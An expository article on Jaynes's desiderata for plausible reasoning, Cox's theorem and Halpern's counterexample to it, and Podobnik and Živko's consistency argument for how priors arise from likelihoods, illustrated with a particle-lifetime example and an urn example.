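# Jaynes's desiderata for plausible reasoning, and why invariance fixes priors for continuous measurements but not for counts

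## The problem of starting from ignorance

Jaynes's desiderata are requirements that the physicist Edwin T. Jaynes, building on Richard Cox and George Pólya, placed on any numerical measure of how plausible a statement is. In brief, degrees of plausibility should be real numbers, agree with common sense and be consistent. Cox showed that the ordinary rules of probability follow from requirements of this kind. Those rules connect probabilities with one another but do not determine which probabilities a person should start with, a question people have argued about for more than two centuries. In *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, Podobnik and Živko (2005) argued that the desiderata also determine the starting probabilities for a large class of measurements on a continuous scale, but not for experiments whose result is a count.

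### Two experiments and Bayes' theorem

A physicist produces an unstable particle of a new kind, starts a clock, and notes the time $t$ at which the particle decays. All the unstable particles that physicists already know follow the same kind of decay law, so there is little doubt about the form of the distribution. It is exponential, with density

$$f(t\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the mean lifetime and the bar stands for "given". A density is not itself a probability: the probability of a decay between $t$ and $t+dt$, for a very short interval $dt$, is $f(t\mid\tau)\,dt$. Nobody yet knows $\tau$, which could be any positive number.

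Now imagine an urn with a great many balls, of which an unknown fraction $\theta$ are white and the rest red. Someone draws a ball, writes down its colour, puts it back, shakes the urn, and goes on like this for $n_0$ draws. The probability that exactly $n$ of them are white is binomial,

$$p(n\mid\theta)=\binom{n_0}{n}\,\theta^{n}(1-\theta)^{n_0-n},$$

where the first factor is the number of orders in which $n$ white balls can turn up.

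Both formulas are sampling distributions, which give the probability (or density) of each possible datum for a fixed value of the parameter. After the experiment the datum is fixed, and the same formula, read as a function of the unknown parameter, is called the likelihood. One white draw has likelihood $\theta$, so it favours an urn with 80% white balls over one with 20% by four to one. One decay at $t=1$ microsecond has likelihood 0.37 if $\tau$ is 1 microsecond, 0.09 if $\tau$ is 10, and less than 0.001 if $\tau$ is 0.1.

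These numbers are not probabilities for the parameter, because the likelihoods do not integrate to 1. The area under the likelihood $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is one half, and the area under the decay likelihood is infinite because the curve falls off only as $1/\tau$ for large $\tau$.

Getting from a likelihood to a probability for the parameter takes Bayes' theorem. The product rule of probability allows two ways of writing the joint density of a lifetime and a decay time, $f(\tau)\,f(t\mid\tau)=f(t)\,f(\tau\mid t)$, and dividing through by $f(t)$ gives

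$$f(\tau\mid t)=\frac{f(\tau)\,f(t\mid\tau)}{\int_0^\infty f(\tau')\,f(t\mid\tau')\,d\tau'}.$$

The prior $f(\tau)$ is the distribution for $\tau$ before the datum is observed, and the posterior $f(\tau\mid t)$ is the distribution afterward. The integral in the denominator only rescales the result so that the total probability is one.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (translated into English in 1902), Laplace considered an urn holding two balls, each either white or black. Two draws with replacement both come out white, so the urn holds either one white ball or two. The probability of drawing white twice is 1/4 if one ball is white and 1 if both are. Laplace treated these two compositions as equally probable beforehand, so their posterior probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5, and the probability of a third white draw is $\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac45\cdot 1=\tfrac{9}{10}$.

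The result depends on the equal weights. If someone had instead filled the urn by tossing a fair coin for the colour of each ball, the mixed composition would have started out twice as probable as the all-white one. The same two draws would then give a probability of 1/3 for the mixed composition, 2/3 for the all-white one, and 5/6 for a third white. Both calculations use the same theorem with different priors.

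The posterior from the first particle decay serves as the prior for the second, and each later decay is treated the same way. But the first decay has no earlier one to supply its prior. Podobnik and Živko base their argument on this gap, because Bayes' theorem can only revise probabilities that have already been assigned. They use "ignorance" in a fairly narrow sense, in which the physicist knows that the decay law is exponential and that $\tau$ is positive, but not the value of $\tau$.

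### The uniform rule

The oldest answer, to spread the prior evenly, goes back to Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which Richard Price sent to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death. Bayes imagined a level table on which a ball is equally likely to come to rest anywhere. The first throw fixes a line across the table, and each later throw counts as a success if the ball stops on one chosen side of the line. Before the first throw, the chance of success is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This follows from how the table is set up, but Bayes proposed the same calculation for any event about which nothing is known beforehand.

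Bayes seems to have been uneasy about assuming an even spread. According to Price's covering letter, he first took it as a postulate, then doubted that everyone would find it reasonable, and moved his reasons to a separate scholium. There he argues that a person who knows nothing about an event has no reason to expect one number of successes in $n$ trials more than another. The table has this property, since each of the $n+1$ possible numbers has chance $1/(n+1)$. He concluded that one may treat the unknown event like the table. This is an argument by analogy, and the biographical entry *Bayes, Thomas* notes that it does not follow from any standard axioms of probability.

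Laplace adopted the rule without any such hesitation, treating every value of an unknown chance between 0 and 1 as a hypothesis and giving all of them the same weight at the start. After $s$ successes in $s$ trials, the probability of another success is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{s+1}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{s}\,d\theta}=\frac{s+1}{s+2}.$$

Laplace used five thousand years of sunrises to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. He immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. He also applied this kind of reasoning beyond counts. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes the memoir as the first widely read presentation of the method, and it covered both binomial parameters and location parameters, which shift a distribution along the line.

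For the mean lifetime the rule runs into trouble immediately. A constant density over all positive $\tau$ has infinite area, so it is an improper prior: a function that people use as a prior although its integral diverges. This need not be fatal, because multiplying by the likelihood may bring the area down to something finite. With a constant prior and one decay it doesn't. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood, whose area is infinite, and no probabilities come out until a second particle has decayed. Starting from $1/\tau$ instead, which is just as improper, a single decay gives the density

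$$\frac{t}{\tau^{2}}\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

whose area is exactly one. Podobnik and Živko arrive at this result, by an argument from symmetry and not because the integral happens to converge.

A deeper trouble is that "evenly" means different things for different parameters. Suppose $y$ is a one-to-one function of $x$. To put $x$ in some interval and to put $y$ in the corresponding interval is to make the same claim in different words, so the two claims must have the same probability. For very short intervals this means $g(y)\,|dy|=f(x)\,|dx|$, or

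$$g(y)=f(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|.$$

If one clock runs five times as fast as another, the tenth second on the slow clock covers seconds 46 to 50 on the fast one. The same probability is spread over five times as many units, so the density is a fifth as large.

The urn is an example. Let $\varphi=\theta^2$, the probability that the next two draws are both white. If $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the density of $\varphi$ is $1/(2\sqrt{\varphi})$, which is concentrated near zero. The probability that $\theta$ is below 1/2 is 1/2, so the probability that $\varphi$ is below 1/4 is also 1/2. But someone who knows just as little and thinks about the urn in terms of $\varphi$ will use a uniform prior for $\varphi$ and give the same claim a probability of 1/4. A uniform density for $\varphi$ is equivalent to the density $2\theta$ for $\theta$, so the second person starts with the same beliefs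 that someone with a uniform prior for $\theta$ would have after one white draw.

The same ambiguity arises if we describe the lifetime $\tau$ by its logarithm. Suppose $\tau$ lies between 1 and 100 microseconds. A uniform prior over $\tau$ gives the range from 1 to 10 a probability of 1/11, while a uniform prior over $\ln\tau$, which corresponds to a density proportional to $1/\tau$, gives it 1/2. The ambiguity is entirely in the prior, not the likelihood, because a white draw has probability 1/2 whether we label the urn $\theta=1/2$ or $\varphi=1/4$.

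In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) said the obvious difficulty with Bayes's rule of assigning a uniform prior is that a prior uniform in one parameter is generally not uniform in another. He saw no criterion for choosing between parameters. He also pointed out that we shouldn't want a prior to keep the same form under every change of parameter. It only has to express the same information, which the rule for transforming densities already ensures. The open question is which parameter a given form applies to.

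Bayes's scholium does answer that question, in a way. The number of white draws is the same however one expresses the parameter, and only the uniform distribution in $\theta$ gives $n$ whites in $n$ draws probability $1/(n+1)$ for every $n$. But this assumes indifference over the counts instead of the parameter, which is no easier to justify. A person could equally claim to have no reason to expect one *sequence* of colours more than another. Taken literally for every number of draws, that claim puts all the probability on $\theta=1/2$, and no run of white balls, however long, would change it.

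Whether a prior can represent ignorance at all is also disputed. In a companion paper, *On Probabilistic Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, Podobnik and Živko call a probability distribution conditional on the lack of information a contradiction in terms. Their 2005 paper illustrates this with two collections of urns. In the first, somebody has filled the urns so that the fractions of white balls are evenly spread from 0 to 1. One urn in five therefore has a fraction between 0.4 and 0.6, and a probability of 0.2 for that range rests on knowledge. In the second, nobody knows how the fractions are spread, so no knowledge supports the same probability.

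Jaynes, by contrast, thought that rejecting the idea of complete ignorance because no such state exists would be as absurd as rejecting Euclidean geometry because no physical point exists. The philosopher of science John D. Norton is closer to Podobnik and Živko. Probabilities over a full set of alternatives must add up to one, so they cannot express ignorance about all of them. For example, the uniform prior for $\theta$ gives a probability of 0.9 that $\theta$ lies outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55, which expresses fairly high confidence rather than ignorance.

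### Relabellings that leave a problem as it was

Some relabellings preserve more than content. Suppose a second physicist times the same decays with a clock that runs $a$ times as fast, and so records $t'=at$ and speaks of a mean lifetime $\tau'=a\tau$. By the density rule, the density of $t'$ is

$$\frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{-t'/(a\tau)}=\frac{1}{\tau'}\,e^{-t'/\tau'}.$$

This is the formula the first physicist started from, with primes added, and the possible values still run from zero to infinity, so nothing in the form of the problem distinguishes one clock from the other. Most relabellings do change the form. The logarithm of $t$ is a valid label for a decay time, but its distribution is not exponential. Adding a constant $b$ to every reading also changes the form, because the recorded times then begin at $b$ instead of zero.

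Changes of clock speed form a transformation group, meaning a set of reversible relabellings closed under composition and inversion. Speeding a clock up by a factor $a$ and then by a factor $b$ speeds it up by $ab$, the factor $1/a$ undoes the factor $a$, and the factor 1 changes nothing. Because $a$ can vary smoothly over the positive numbers, this is a continuous group, or Lie group. A family of sampling distributions is invariant under a group if each relabelling of the data in the group has a matching relabelling of the parameter, so that the same formula gives the distribution of the new datum when the new parameter is put in. The family of exponential distributions is invariant under changes of clock speed. The binomial family also has a symmetry, because exchanging the names "white" and "red" turns $n$ into $n_0-n$ and $\theta$ into $1-\theta$ but leaves the formula unchanged. But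 that group has only two members, the exchange and the relabelling that does nothing, with no gradual path between them.

Jaynes used invariance to make the idea of equal ignorance definite. He required that two problems with the same prior information get the same prior probabilities. The people who start from $\theta$ and from $\theta^2$ do not have the same prior information, because their sampling distributions have different formulas, so the requirement does not oblige them to use the same prior function. It does apply to the two physicists with their clocks, who have the same formula over the same range. If neither knows anything about the lifetime, neither has a reason to choose a different prior function from the other.

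The difficulty with counts arises when the data are discrete but the parameter is continuous. In the urn with a great many balls, the datum $n$ is a whole number, while $\theta$ can take any value between 0 and 1. In Laplace's two-ball urn, the parameter itself is discrete, since the white fraction can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. Renaming a discrete parameter leaves each probability unchanged because the conversion involves no derivative, but one must still justify the weights, as the coin-tossing version showed. In 1968 Jaynes thought that the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution compatible with what is known, might already solve the problem for discrete priors. The continuous case required a further principle.

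Jaynes described the translation of prior information into a prior as the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory" in *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, a chapter of his textbook, which was published in 2003, after his death. For both the particle and the urn, the question is whether consistency requirements alone can determine the prior.

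## The desiderata and what Cox's theorem derives from them

Whether consistency can determine a prior depends on what consistency requires. Jaynes's desiderata combine two earlier lines of work, one purely qualitative and one mathematical.

### Pólya, Cox and Jaynes

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the mathematician George Pólya collected patterns in how people come to believe things they cannot yet prove. In one pattern, if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more plausible. For example, rain by ten o'clock implies clouds before ten, so a cloudy sky at a quarter to ten makes the rain more plausible without proving it. Pólya saw that these patterns agree with the calculus of probability as Laplace had developed it. But according to Podobnik and Živko, he thought that people should apply the calculus to plausible reasoning only qualitatively, without numerical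 values.

The physicist Richard Cox published his theorem in 1946. His aim, quoted by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, was to derive the rules of probability from two primitive notions that appeal to common sense and do not involve an "ensemble", a large collection of similar cases. One notion is that the plausibility of "not A" depends on the plausibility of A. The other is that the plausibility of "A and B" depends on how plausible A is and how plausible B is once we accept A.

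Jaynes began lecturing on Pólya's book at Stanford in 1956. He thought that Pólya had shown plausible reasoning to agree with probability theory in too much detail for the agreement to be only qualitative, and that Cox's theorem supplied what was missing. Besides the desiderata used in the theorem, he listed two "interface" conditions on how a reasoner should treat evidence.

### The three desiderata

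Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, the textbook that reached print in 2003, imagined a robot that reasons about statements, each either true or false. The symbol $A\mid C$ stands for the plausibility that the robot assigns to A when it knows C, and has no meaning if C contradicts itself. The robot's designers want it to meet these conditions:

- **I.** Real numbers represent degrees of plausibility.
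- **II.** The robot's reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense.
- **IIIa.** If the robot can reach a conclusion by several routes, they all give the same result.
- **IIIb.** The robot uses all the evidence it has that bears on a question, and never picks out a part of it arbitrarily.
- **IIIc.** The robot represents equal states of knowledge by equal plausibilities. If it knows the same things in two problems, apart from the labels on the statements, it assigns the same plausibilities in both.

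Jaynes called these desiderata rather than axioms because they state goals. Whether any system can meet them, and whether only one can, are mathematical questions.

Norton objects to desideratum I, arguing that one number may not capture a belief and that some pairs of beliefs may not be comparable at all. Caticha (2009), in *Quantifying Rational Belief*, replies that the number measures only the intensity of a belief, and that an intensity can by definition only be greater or smaller. This reply assumes that any two beliefs have comparable intensities, which Norton doubts.

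Jaynes used desideratum II, "common sense", to fix the direction in which plausibilities change with new information. Suppose that a darker sky makes rain more plausible but does not change the plausibility of a flooded road given rain. Then "no rain" must become less plausible, and "rain and a flooded road" must become more plausible or stay the same. He also wanted tiny changes in one plausibility to cause only tiny changes in the others, and *A framework for general discrete probability calculations* (2026) takes "common sense" to mean this continuity requirement. Podobnik and Živko explicitly assume twice-differentiable functions for "not" and "and", and they require that the plausibility of any statement can take every value in some interval as the state of knowledge varies. They add a fourth desideratum, that every assigned plausibility be testable.

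### The product rule

Suppose the robot knows C and wants the plausibility of "A and B", written $AB\mid C$. It can first judge B, and then judge A on the assumption that B is true. If B is false, nothing about A matters any more. So there should be a function $F$ with

$$AB\mid C=F(B\mid C,\;A\mid BC).$$

The separate plausibilities $A\mid C$ and $B\mid C$ are not enough to determine $AB\mid C$. In Jaynes's example, it is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that they have a brown right eye, but hardly plausible that they have both. Blue eyes and black hair may be just as plausible separately, but the combination is much more plausible than one blue eye and one brown. Myron Tribus examined the eleven ways of choosing two or more of the four plausibilities $A\mid C$, $B\mid C$, $A\mid BC$ and $B\mid AC$. All but the choice above and its mirror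 image can violate common sense in some extreme case. Caticha finds this elimination not completely satisfactory and derives the same rules by starting from "or" instead of "not".

Now take three statements, and let $x=C\mid D$, $y=B\mid CD$ and $z=A\mid BCD$. The robot can find the plausibility of $ABC$ by treating $BC$ as a single statement or by treating $AB$ as one. Desideratum IIIa requires the two routes to agree:

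$$F(F(x,y),z)=F(x,F(y,z)).$$

This is the associativity equation, and many reasonable-looking rules fail it. If the robot took averages, $F(x,y)=(x+y)/2$, then for $x=0.8$, $y=0.4$ and $z=0.2$ it would get $F(F(x,y),z)=0.4$ but $F(x,F(y,z))=0.55$ for the same statement.

Multiplication passes. So does any rule that amounts to multiplication on another scale, where the robot converts both numbers with some function $w$, multiplies them, and converts the product back. Cox proved that there are no other solutions if $F$ is smooth and increasing. His proof starts by writing $u=F(x,y)$ and $v=F(y,z)$, so that the equation becomes $F(x,v)=F(u,z)$. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the derivatives of $F$ with respect to its two arguments, and let $G=F_2/F_1$. Differentiating the equation by $x$ and by $y$, and dividing one result by the other, gives

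$$G(x,v)\,F_1(y,z)=G(x,y),\qquad G(x,v)\,F_2(y,z)=G(x,y)\,G(y,z),$$

where the second equation is the first multiplied by $G(y,z)$. Since $F_1(y,z)$ and $F_2(y,z)$ are the derivatives of $v$, the left side of the first equation differentiated by $z$ equals the left side of the second differentiated by $y$. The first of these derivatives is zero, because $G(x,y)$ does not contain $z$. Therefore $G(x,y)\,G(y,z)$ does not depend on $y$, which is possible only if $G(x,y)=r\,H(x)/H(y)$ for some constant $r$ and some function $H$. Putting this back in gives

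$$\frac{dv}{H(v)}=\frac{dy}{H(y)}+r\,\frac{dz}{H(z)}.$$

With $w(x)=\exp\int dx/H(x)$, this integrates to $w(v)=w(y)\,w(z)^r$. The associativity equation then forces $r^2=r$, so $r=1$, since $r=0$ would mean that $F$ ignores its second argument. The result is the product rule,

$$w(AB\mid C)=w(B\mid C)\,w(A\mid BC).$$

The product rule also fixes the values of $w$ for certain and impossible statements. If A is certain given C, then "A and B" is equivalent to B, so $w(B\mid C)=w(A\mid C)\,w(B\mid C)$. This holds for every B, so $w(A\mid C)=1$. A similar argument shows that $w$ is either zero or infinity for an impossible statement. Replacing $w$ by $1/w$ turns one choice into the other, so the choice is a convention, and Jaynes chose zero.

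### Negation and the sum rule

For negation, write $\bar A$ for "not A" and suppose that $w(\bar A\mid C)=S(w(A\mid C))$ for some decreasing function $S$. Negating a statement twice gives it back, so $S(S(x))=x$. This leaves many candidates, among them $1-x$ and $(1-x)/(1+x)$, and the product rule has to narrow them down. Since B is the negation of $\bar B$,

$$w(AB\mid C)=w(A\mid C)\,S\!\left(\frac{w(A\bar B\mid C)}{w(A\mid C)}\right).$$

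The left side stays the same when A and B trade places, so the right side must too. Choose A and B so that at least one of them has to be true. Then "A and not B" is the same statement as "not B", and "B and not A" is the same as "not A". With $x=w(A\mid C)$ and $y=w(B\mid C)$, the right side becomes

$$T(x,y)=x\,S\bigl(S(y)/x\bigr),$$

and the condition is that $T(x,y)=T(y,x)$.

The candidate $(1-x)/(1+x)$ fails, because for $x=0.9$ and $y=0.5$ the two sides are 0.414 and 0.405. Cox showed that the solutions are

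$$S(x)=(1-x^m)^{1/m}$$

for any positive $m$. They do satisfy the condition, since both sides then equal $(x^m+y^m-1)^{1/m}$.

It follows that $w^m(A\mid C)+w^m(\bar A\mid C)=1$. Jaynes gave the name "probability" to the quantity $p=w^m$, which obeys

$$p(AB\mid C)=p(B\mid C)\,p(A\mid BC),\qquad p(A\mid C)+p(\bar A\mid C)=1.$$

These are the product and sum rules. Every compound statement can be built from "and" and "not", so these two rules imply the others, including $p(A\text{ or }B\mid C)=p(A\mid C)+p(B\mid C)-p(AB\mid C)$. Bayes' theorem follows from writing the product rule in both orders and equating the results.

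The rules are unique only up to a change of scale. A robot could store square roots of probabilities, so that a statement and its negation might have the values 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to one. Or it could store logarithms, as in an example by Podobnik and Živko, and add them instead of multiplying. Either robot would rank statements in the same order as one that uses ordinary probabilities. If "and" must correspond to multiplication, the only freedom left is the choice of $m$ above. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes the calculus as unique up to this constant exponent.

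The product rule also puts numbers on Pólya's patterns. If A implies B, then $p(B\mid AC)=1$, and

$$p(A\mid BC)=\frac{p(A\mid C)}{p(B\mid C)},$$

which is never less than $p(A\mid C)$. If rain has probability 0.2 and clouds 0.4, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.5. In a place where clouds have probability 0.8, it rises only to 0.25. Pólya's version has the direction of the change but not the size.

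### Halpern's counterexample

Cox's proof has a weak point at the associativity equation. Desideratum IIIa guarantees the equation only for triples $x,y,z$ that occur together as the plausibilities of three successive steps in the robot's problem. If the robot reasons about finitely many statements, there are only finitely many such triples, but the proof treats $x$, $y$ and $z$ as free variables and differentiates with respect to them.

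Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, which first appeared as a conference paper in 1996, showed that this matters. He gave a weight to each of twelve possibilities, arranged in four groups of three. Normally the plausibility of a set V given a set U is the weight of the part of V that lies in U, divided by the weight of U, as in ordinary probability. But whenever U contains the whole of the last group, Halpern moves a tiny amount $\delta$ of weight from the first member of that group to the second. The table gives the weights within each group (the groups differ in weight by large powers of ten) and the value that $F$ must take for the robot to obtain the plausibility of the first member.

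| Group | Weights | Value that $F$ must take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | $F(5/11,\,3/5)=3/11$ |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | $F(11/19,\,5/11)=5/19$ |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | $F(11/19,\,3/11)=3/19$ |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | $F(5/19,\,3/5)=(3-\delta)/19$ |

In group 1, for example, the first two members have 5/11 of the weight, and the first has 3/5 of what those two have.

With $x=11/19$, $y=5/11$ and $z=3/5$, groups 2 and 4 give $F(F(x,y),z)=(3-\delta)/19$, while groups 1 and 3 give $F(x,F(y,z))=3/19$. So $F$ is not associative, and Halpern proved that no rescaling can turn this system into probability. Yet the robot never contradicts itself, because the twelve possibilities contain no sequence of nested sets with successive plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, so it never computes both sides for the same statement. Requiring $F$ to be smooth doesn't rule out this example, because $F$ can be infinitely differentiable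 and strictly increasing wherever neither argument is zero, with $S(x)=1-x$.

An older example, by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, is easier to dismiss. They set the plausibility of "A and B" to the smaller of $A\mid BC$ and $B\mid C$. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) also has Cox-style axioms that require only a continuous rule that never decreases. Under those axioms, taking the minimum leads to possibility theory, a rival calculus of uncertainty, while multiplication leads to probability if additivity is also imposed. But the minimum conflicts with common sense as Jaynes understood it. If $B\mid C$ rises from 0.90 to 0.95 while $A\mid BC$ stays at 0.4, he required "A and B" to become more plausible, and the minimum stays at 0.4.

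Halpern's function obeys that requirement, so ruling out the function takes a further assumption. Jeff Paris had stated one in 1994, which Halpern calls a density requirement. It requires that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, the domain contain four nested sets whose successive conditional plausibilities come as close to those numbers as one likes. With this assumption, continuity extends the associativity equation to all values, but no finite domain can satisfy the density requirement.

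Halpern at first believed that Cox had overlooked the problem, but he accepted Paul Snow's correction that Cox had explicitly assumed in 1946 that associativity holds for all values. Halpern did not think this assumption made the theorem more compelling, because it covers plausibilities that no statement in the problem has, and the equation for $S$ needs a similar assumption.

This has little practical effect. The amount $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, and Halpern conjectured that all such functions are in some sense close to a probability. He did not suggest giving up probability, which has many other justifications. But *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) goes too far in stating that every method other than Bayesian updating would lead to contradictions in reasoning, because Halpern's function leads to none in a single finite problem.

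### One rule for every problem

The usual reply is that nobody wants a separate logic for each problem. One way to develop this reply is to enlarge the domain. Adding a long series of coin tosses to Halpern's twelve possibilities lets the robot form many new nested sets by combining the two. If the same $F$ has to work for all these sets, and they fill the range densely enough, the failure of associativity becomes a contradiction. Halpern proved a version of Cox's theorem for domains that can be extended this way. His reservation is that the extension makes the robot hold beliefs about events nobody had asked about.

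A second version of the theorem holds even if each domain is finite. It assumes that the same $F$ and $S$ apply in every domain of some large family, and that the required triples occur somewhere in the family, though not all in one domain. Halpern thinks this fits what Cox and Jaynes had in mind. Jaynes insisted on starting every problem from a finite set of statements, and his robot was to use the same rules for all of them. Caticha defends this approach by arguing that people with different information about different subjects will assign all sorts of values to $x$, $y$ and $z$, so a method they can all use must be associative for all those values.

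This seems a good answer for anyone who, like Jaynes, wants a general theory of inference. But it excludes a scale of belief with only finitely many grades, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely". That exclusion matters little in the lifetime problem, since the physicist has to consider the statement "$\tau$ is less than $a$" for every positive $a$ anyway.

Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, wanted an assumption that also covers a single roll of two dice. They replace density with the requirement that the rules still work when one imagines the same experiment repeated. Statements about separate repetitions do not affect each other's plausibility, so any three plausibilities in the original problem can serve as successive steps in the repeated one, which removes Halpern's loophole. The rest of the proof is less secure because they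 derive the continuity of $F$ from an axiom about increasing sequences of events. In a finite domain, such a sequence stops growing after finitely many steps, so the axiom does little to establish continuity. *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026), a work in progress, applies the idea of repetition to event spaces more general than those of classical logic. *The Cox Theorem* dispenses with continuity and differentiability by giving plausible values to unknown quantities as well as to statements.

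Density is not the only disputed assumption. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, lists the objectors to a version of Cox's requirements in which density has to hold only across all states of background information. Glenn Shafer rejects real-valued plausibilities and the assumed functions for "not" and "and", and Mark Colyvan rejects the premise that every statement is either true or false. Van Horn's own theorem does without real numbers, density and the two functions. He requires instead that:

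- logically equivalent statements be interchangeable;
- defining a new symbol change nothing;
- irrelevant information change nothing;
- a statement be strictly less plausible than another if it implies the other but not the reverse.

These requirements let him derive more than Cox did, because they also determine the numerical values of the probabilities. The probability of A given X is the fraction of the true-or-false assignments satisfying X that also satisfy A. If all we know is "A or B", three assignments remain and A is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3.

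For the urn, however, this has the strange result that the robot never learns from the draws. Let one symbol stand for "white on the first draw", another for "white on the second", and so on, with no other premise. After any number of white draws, half of the remaining assignments make the next one white, so its probability stays at 1/2. Van Horn holds that any connection between the draws belongs in the premise, but he leaves open whether logical statements can express every "soft" connection of this kind. In the urn, the draws are connected only through an unknown fraction $\theta$.

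### Rules without starting values

Cox's theorem fixes only two probabilities, 0 for impossibility and 1 for certainty. If one robot gives a probability of 0.5 that the next ball is white and another gives 0.9, both obey the product and sum rules, provided they give red 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. In the lifetime problem, the theorem allows any density for $\tau$ that integrates to one. Podobnik and Živko repeat Cox's remark that we can hardly suppose that every reasonable expectation has a precise numerical value.

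Jaynes used IIIc, which he had not needed for the two rules, to obtain numerical probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of $n$ statements is true, and that the robot's information gives it no reason to prefer any of them. If we exchange the labels of two statements, the robot faces a second problem in which it knows exactly what it knew in the first, so IIIc requires it to give each label the same probability as before. But each of the two labels now belongs to the other statement, so the two statements must be equally probable. The same holds for every pair, and the probabilities add up to one, so each is $1/n$. For an urn with ten balls of the same size and weight, three of them black, the probability of drawing a black ball is therefore 3/10.

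This argument needs a finite list of alternatives that the robot can exchange without changing what it knows. A lifetime between 1 and 100 microseconds has no such list. Dividing the range into many small cells of equal probability brings back the conflict between the uniform prior and $1/\tau$, because the cells could have equal width in $\tau$ or in $\ln\tau$. Neither set of cells meets the condition, because the physicist knows that cells of short and long lifetimes predict different decay times. Changing the speed of the clock does leave the form of the problem unchanged, and Podobnik and Živko apply IIIc to relabellings of this kind.

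## Why the first inference must be the likelihood times a factor

Before comparing one clock with another, Podobnik and Živko use desideratum IIIa, which requires that different ways of reasoning to a conclusion give the same result. They start with the density that the physicist assigns to the lifetime after a single decay, rather than with what the physicist believes before it. They treat this density as an unknown function and ask what form it must have for the physicist to handle a second decay consistently.

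### Two data in either order

Let $\theta$ be the unknown parameter, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent data with the same sampling distribution $f(x\mid\theta)$. After $x_1$ alone, the density for the parameter is $f(\theta\mid x_1)$, whatever that may be. It serves as the prior for $x_2$, so Bayes' theorem gives

$$f(\theta\mid x_1,x_2)=\frac{f(\theta\mid x_1)\,f(x_2\mid\theta)}{Z_{12}},$$

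where $Z_{12}$ is the number that makes the area one. Someone who takes $x_2$ first gets the same expression with the labels exchanged. Both people have used the same two data, so IIIa requires

$$\frac{f(\theta\mid x_1)\,f(x_2\mid\theta)}{Z_{12}}=\frac{f(\theta\mid x_2)\,f(x_1\mid\theta)}{Z_{21}}.$$

Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. Suppose a physicist decides that, after one decay at time $t$, the lifetime $\tau$ should have the exponential density $f(\tau\mid t)=e^{-\tau/t}/t$, with mean $t$. Two particles decay, one at 1 microsecond and the other at 3. If the physicist applies the rule to the decay at 1 microsecond and then updates on the other by Bayes' theorem, the final density is about 5,400 times as large at $\tau=1$ microsecond as at $\tau=10$ microseconds. If the physicist starts with the decay at 3 microseconds instead, the ratio is about 82.

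To find the rules that pass, take the logarithm of both sides of the requirement and differentiate with respect to $\theta$. The numbers $Z_{12}$ and $Z_{21}$ do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out, and moving everything about $x_1$ to the left gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln f(\theta\mid x_1)-\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln f(x_1\mid\theta)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln f(\theta\mid x_2)-\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln f(x_2\mid\theta).$$

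The left side does not contain $x_2$ and the right side does not contain $x_1$, yet they agree for all possible data. Each side must therefore equal some function $h(\theta)$ of the parameter alone. Integrating over $\theta$ and undoing the logarithm gives

$$f(\theta\mid x)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,f(x\mid\theta)}{\eta(x)},\qquad \pi(\theta)=\exp\int h(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad \eta(x)=\int\pi(\theta)\,f(x\mid\theta)\,d\theta.$$

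Podobnik and Živko call this result the Consistency Theorem and the function $\pi(\theta)$ the consistency factor. For two decays, the product is $\pi(\tau)\,\tau^{-2}e^{-(t_1+t_2)/\tau}$, which does not depend on the order of the decays.

The theorem requires the factor to be the same for every datum. It places no constraint on the density for a single datum, because any positive density can be divided by the likelihood to give a factor. But a physicist who has settled on the density $e^{-1/\tau}/\tau^2$ after a decay at 1 microsecond has a factor of $1/\tau$, and must therefore use $3e^{-3/\tau}/\tau^2$ after a decay at 3 microseconds.

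### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the parameter has a density after one datum. Someone who thinks a single decay is too little evidence for numerical probabilities can reject this assumption without making any mistake in the algebra.

The proof also assumes that the same rule turns either datum into a density. Desideratum IIIc supports this, since two decays of the same kind differ only in their labels. The proof relies on Bayes' theorem for the second datum, and therefore on Cox's theorem and its assumptions.

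Differentiability turns out to be dispensable. In *On Probabilistic Parametric Inference* (2008), Podobnik and Živko compare two parameter values, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, instead of taking a derivative. Write $K(x,\theta)$ for the density $f(\theta\mid x)$ divided by the likelihood $f(x\mid\theta)$. The requirement that the order should not matter then becomes

$$\frac{K(x_1,\theta')}{K(x_1,\theta)}=\frac{K(x_2,\theta')}{K(x_2,\theta)}.$$

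Again, neither side can depend on the data. Fixing $\theta'$ at a reference value shows that $K$ is a function of $\theta$ times a function of $x$, which is the theorem. This version needs only parameter values at which the likelihoods are positive.

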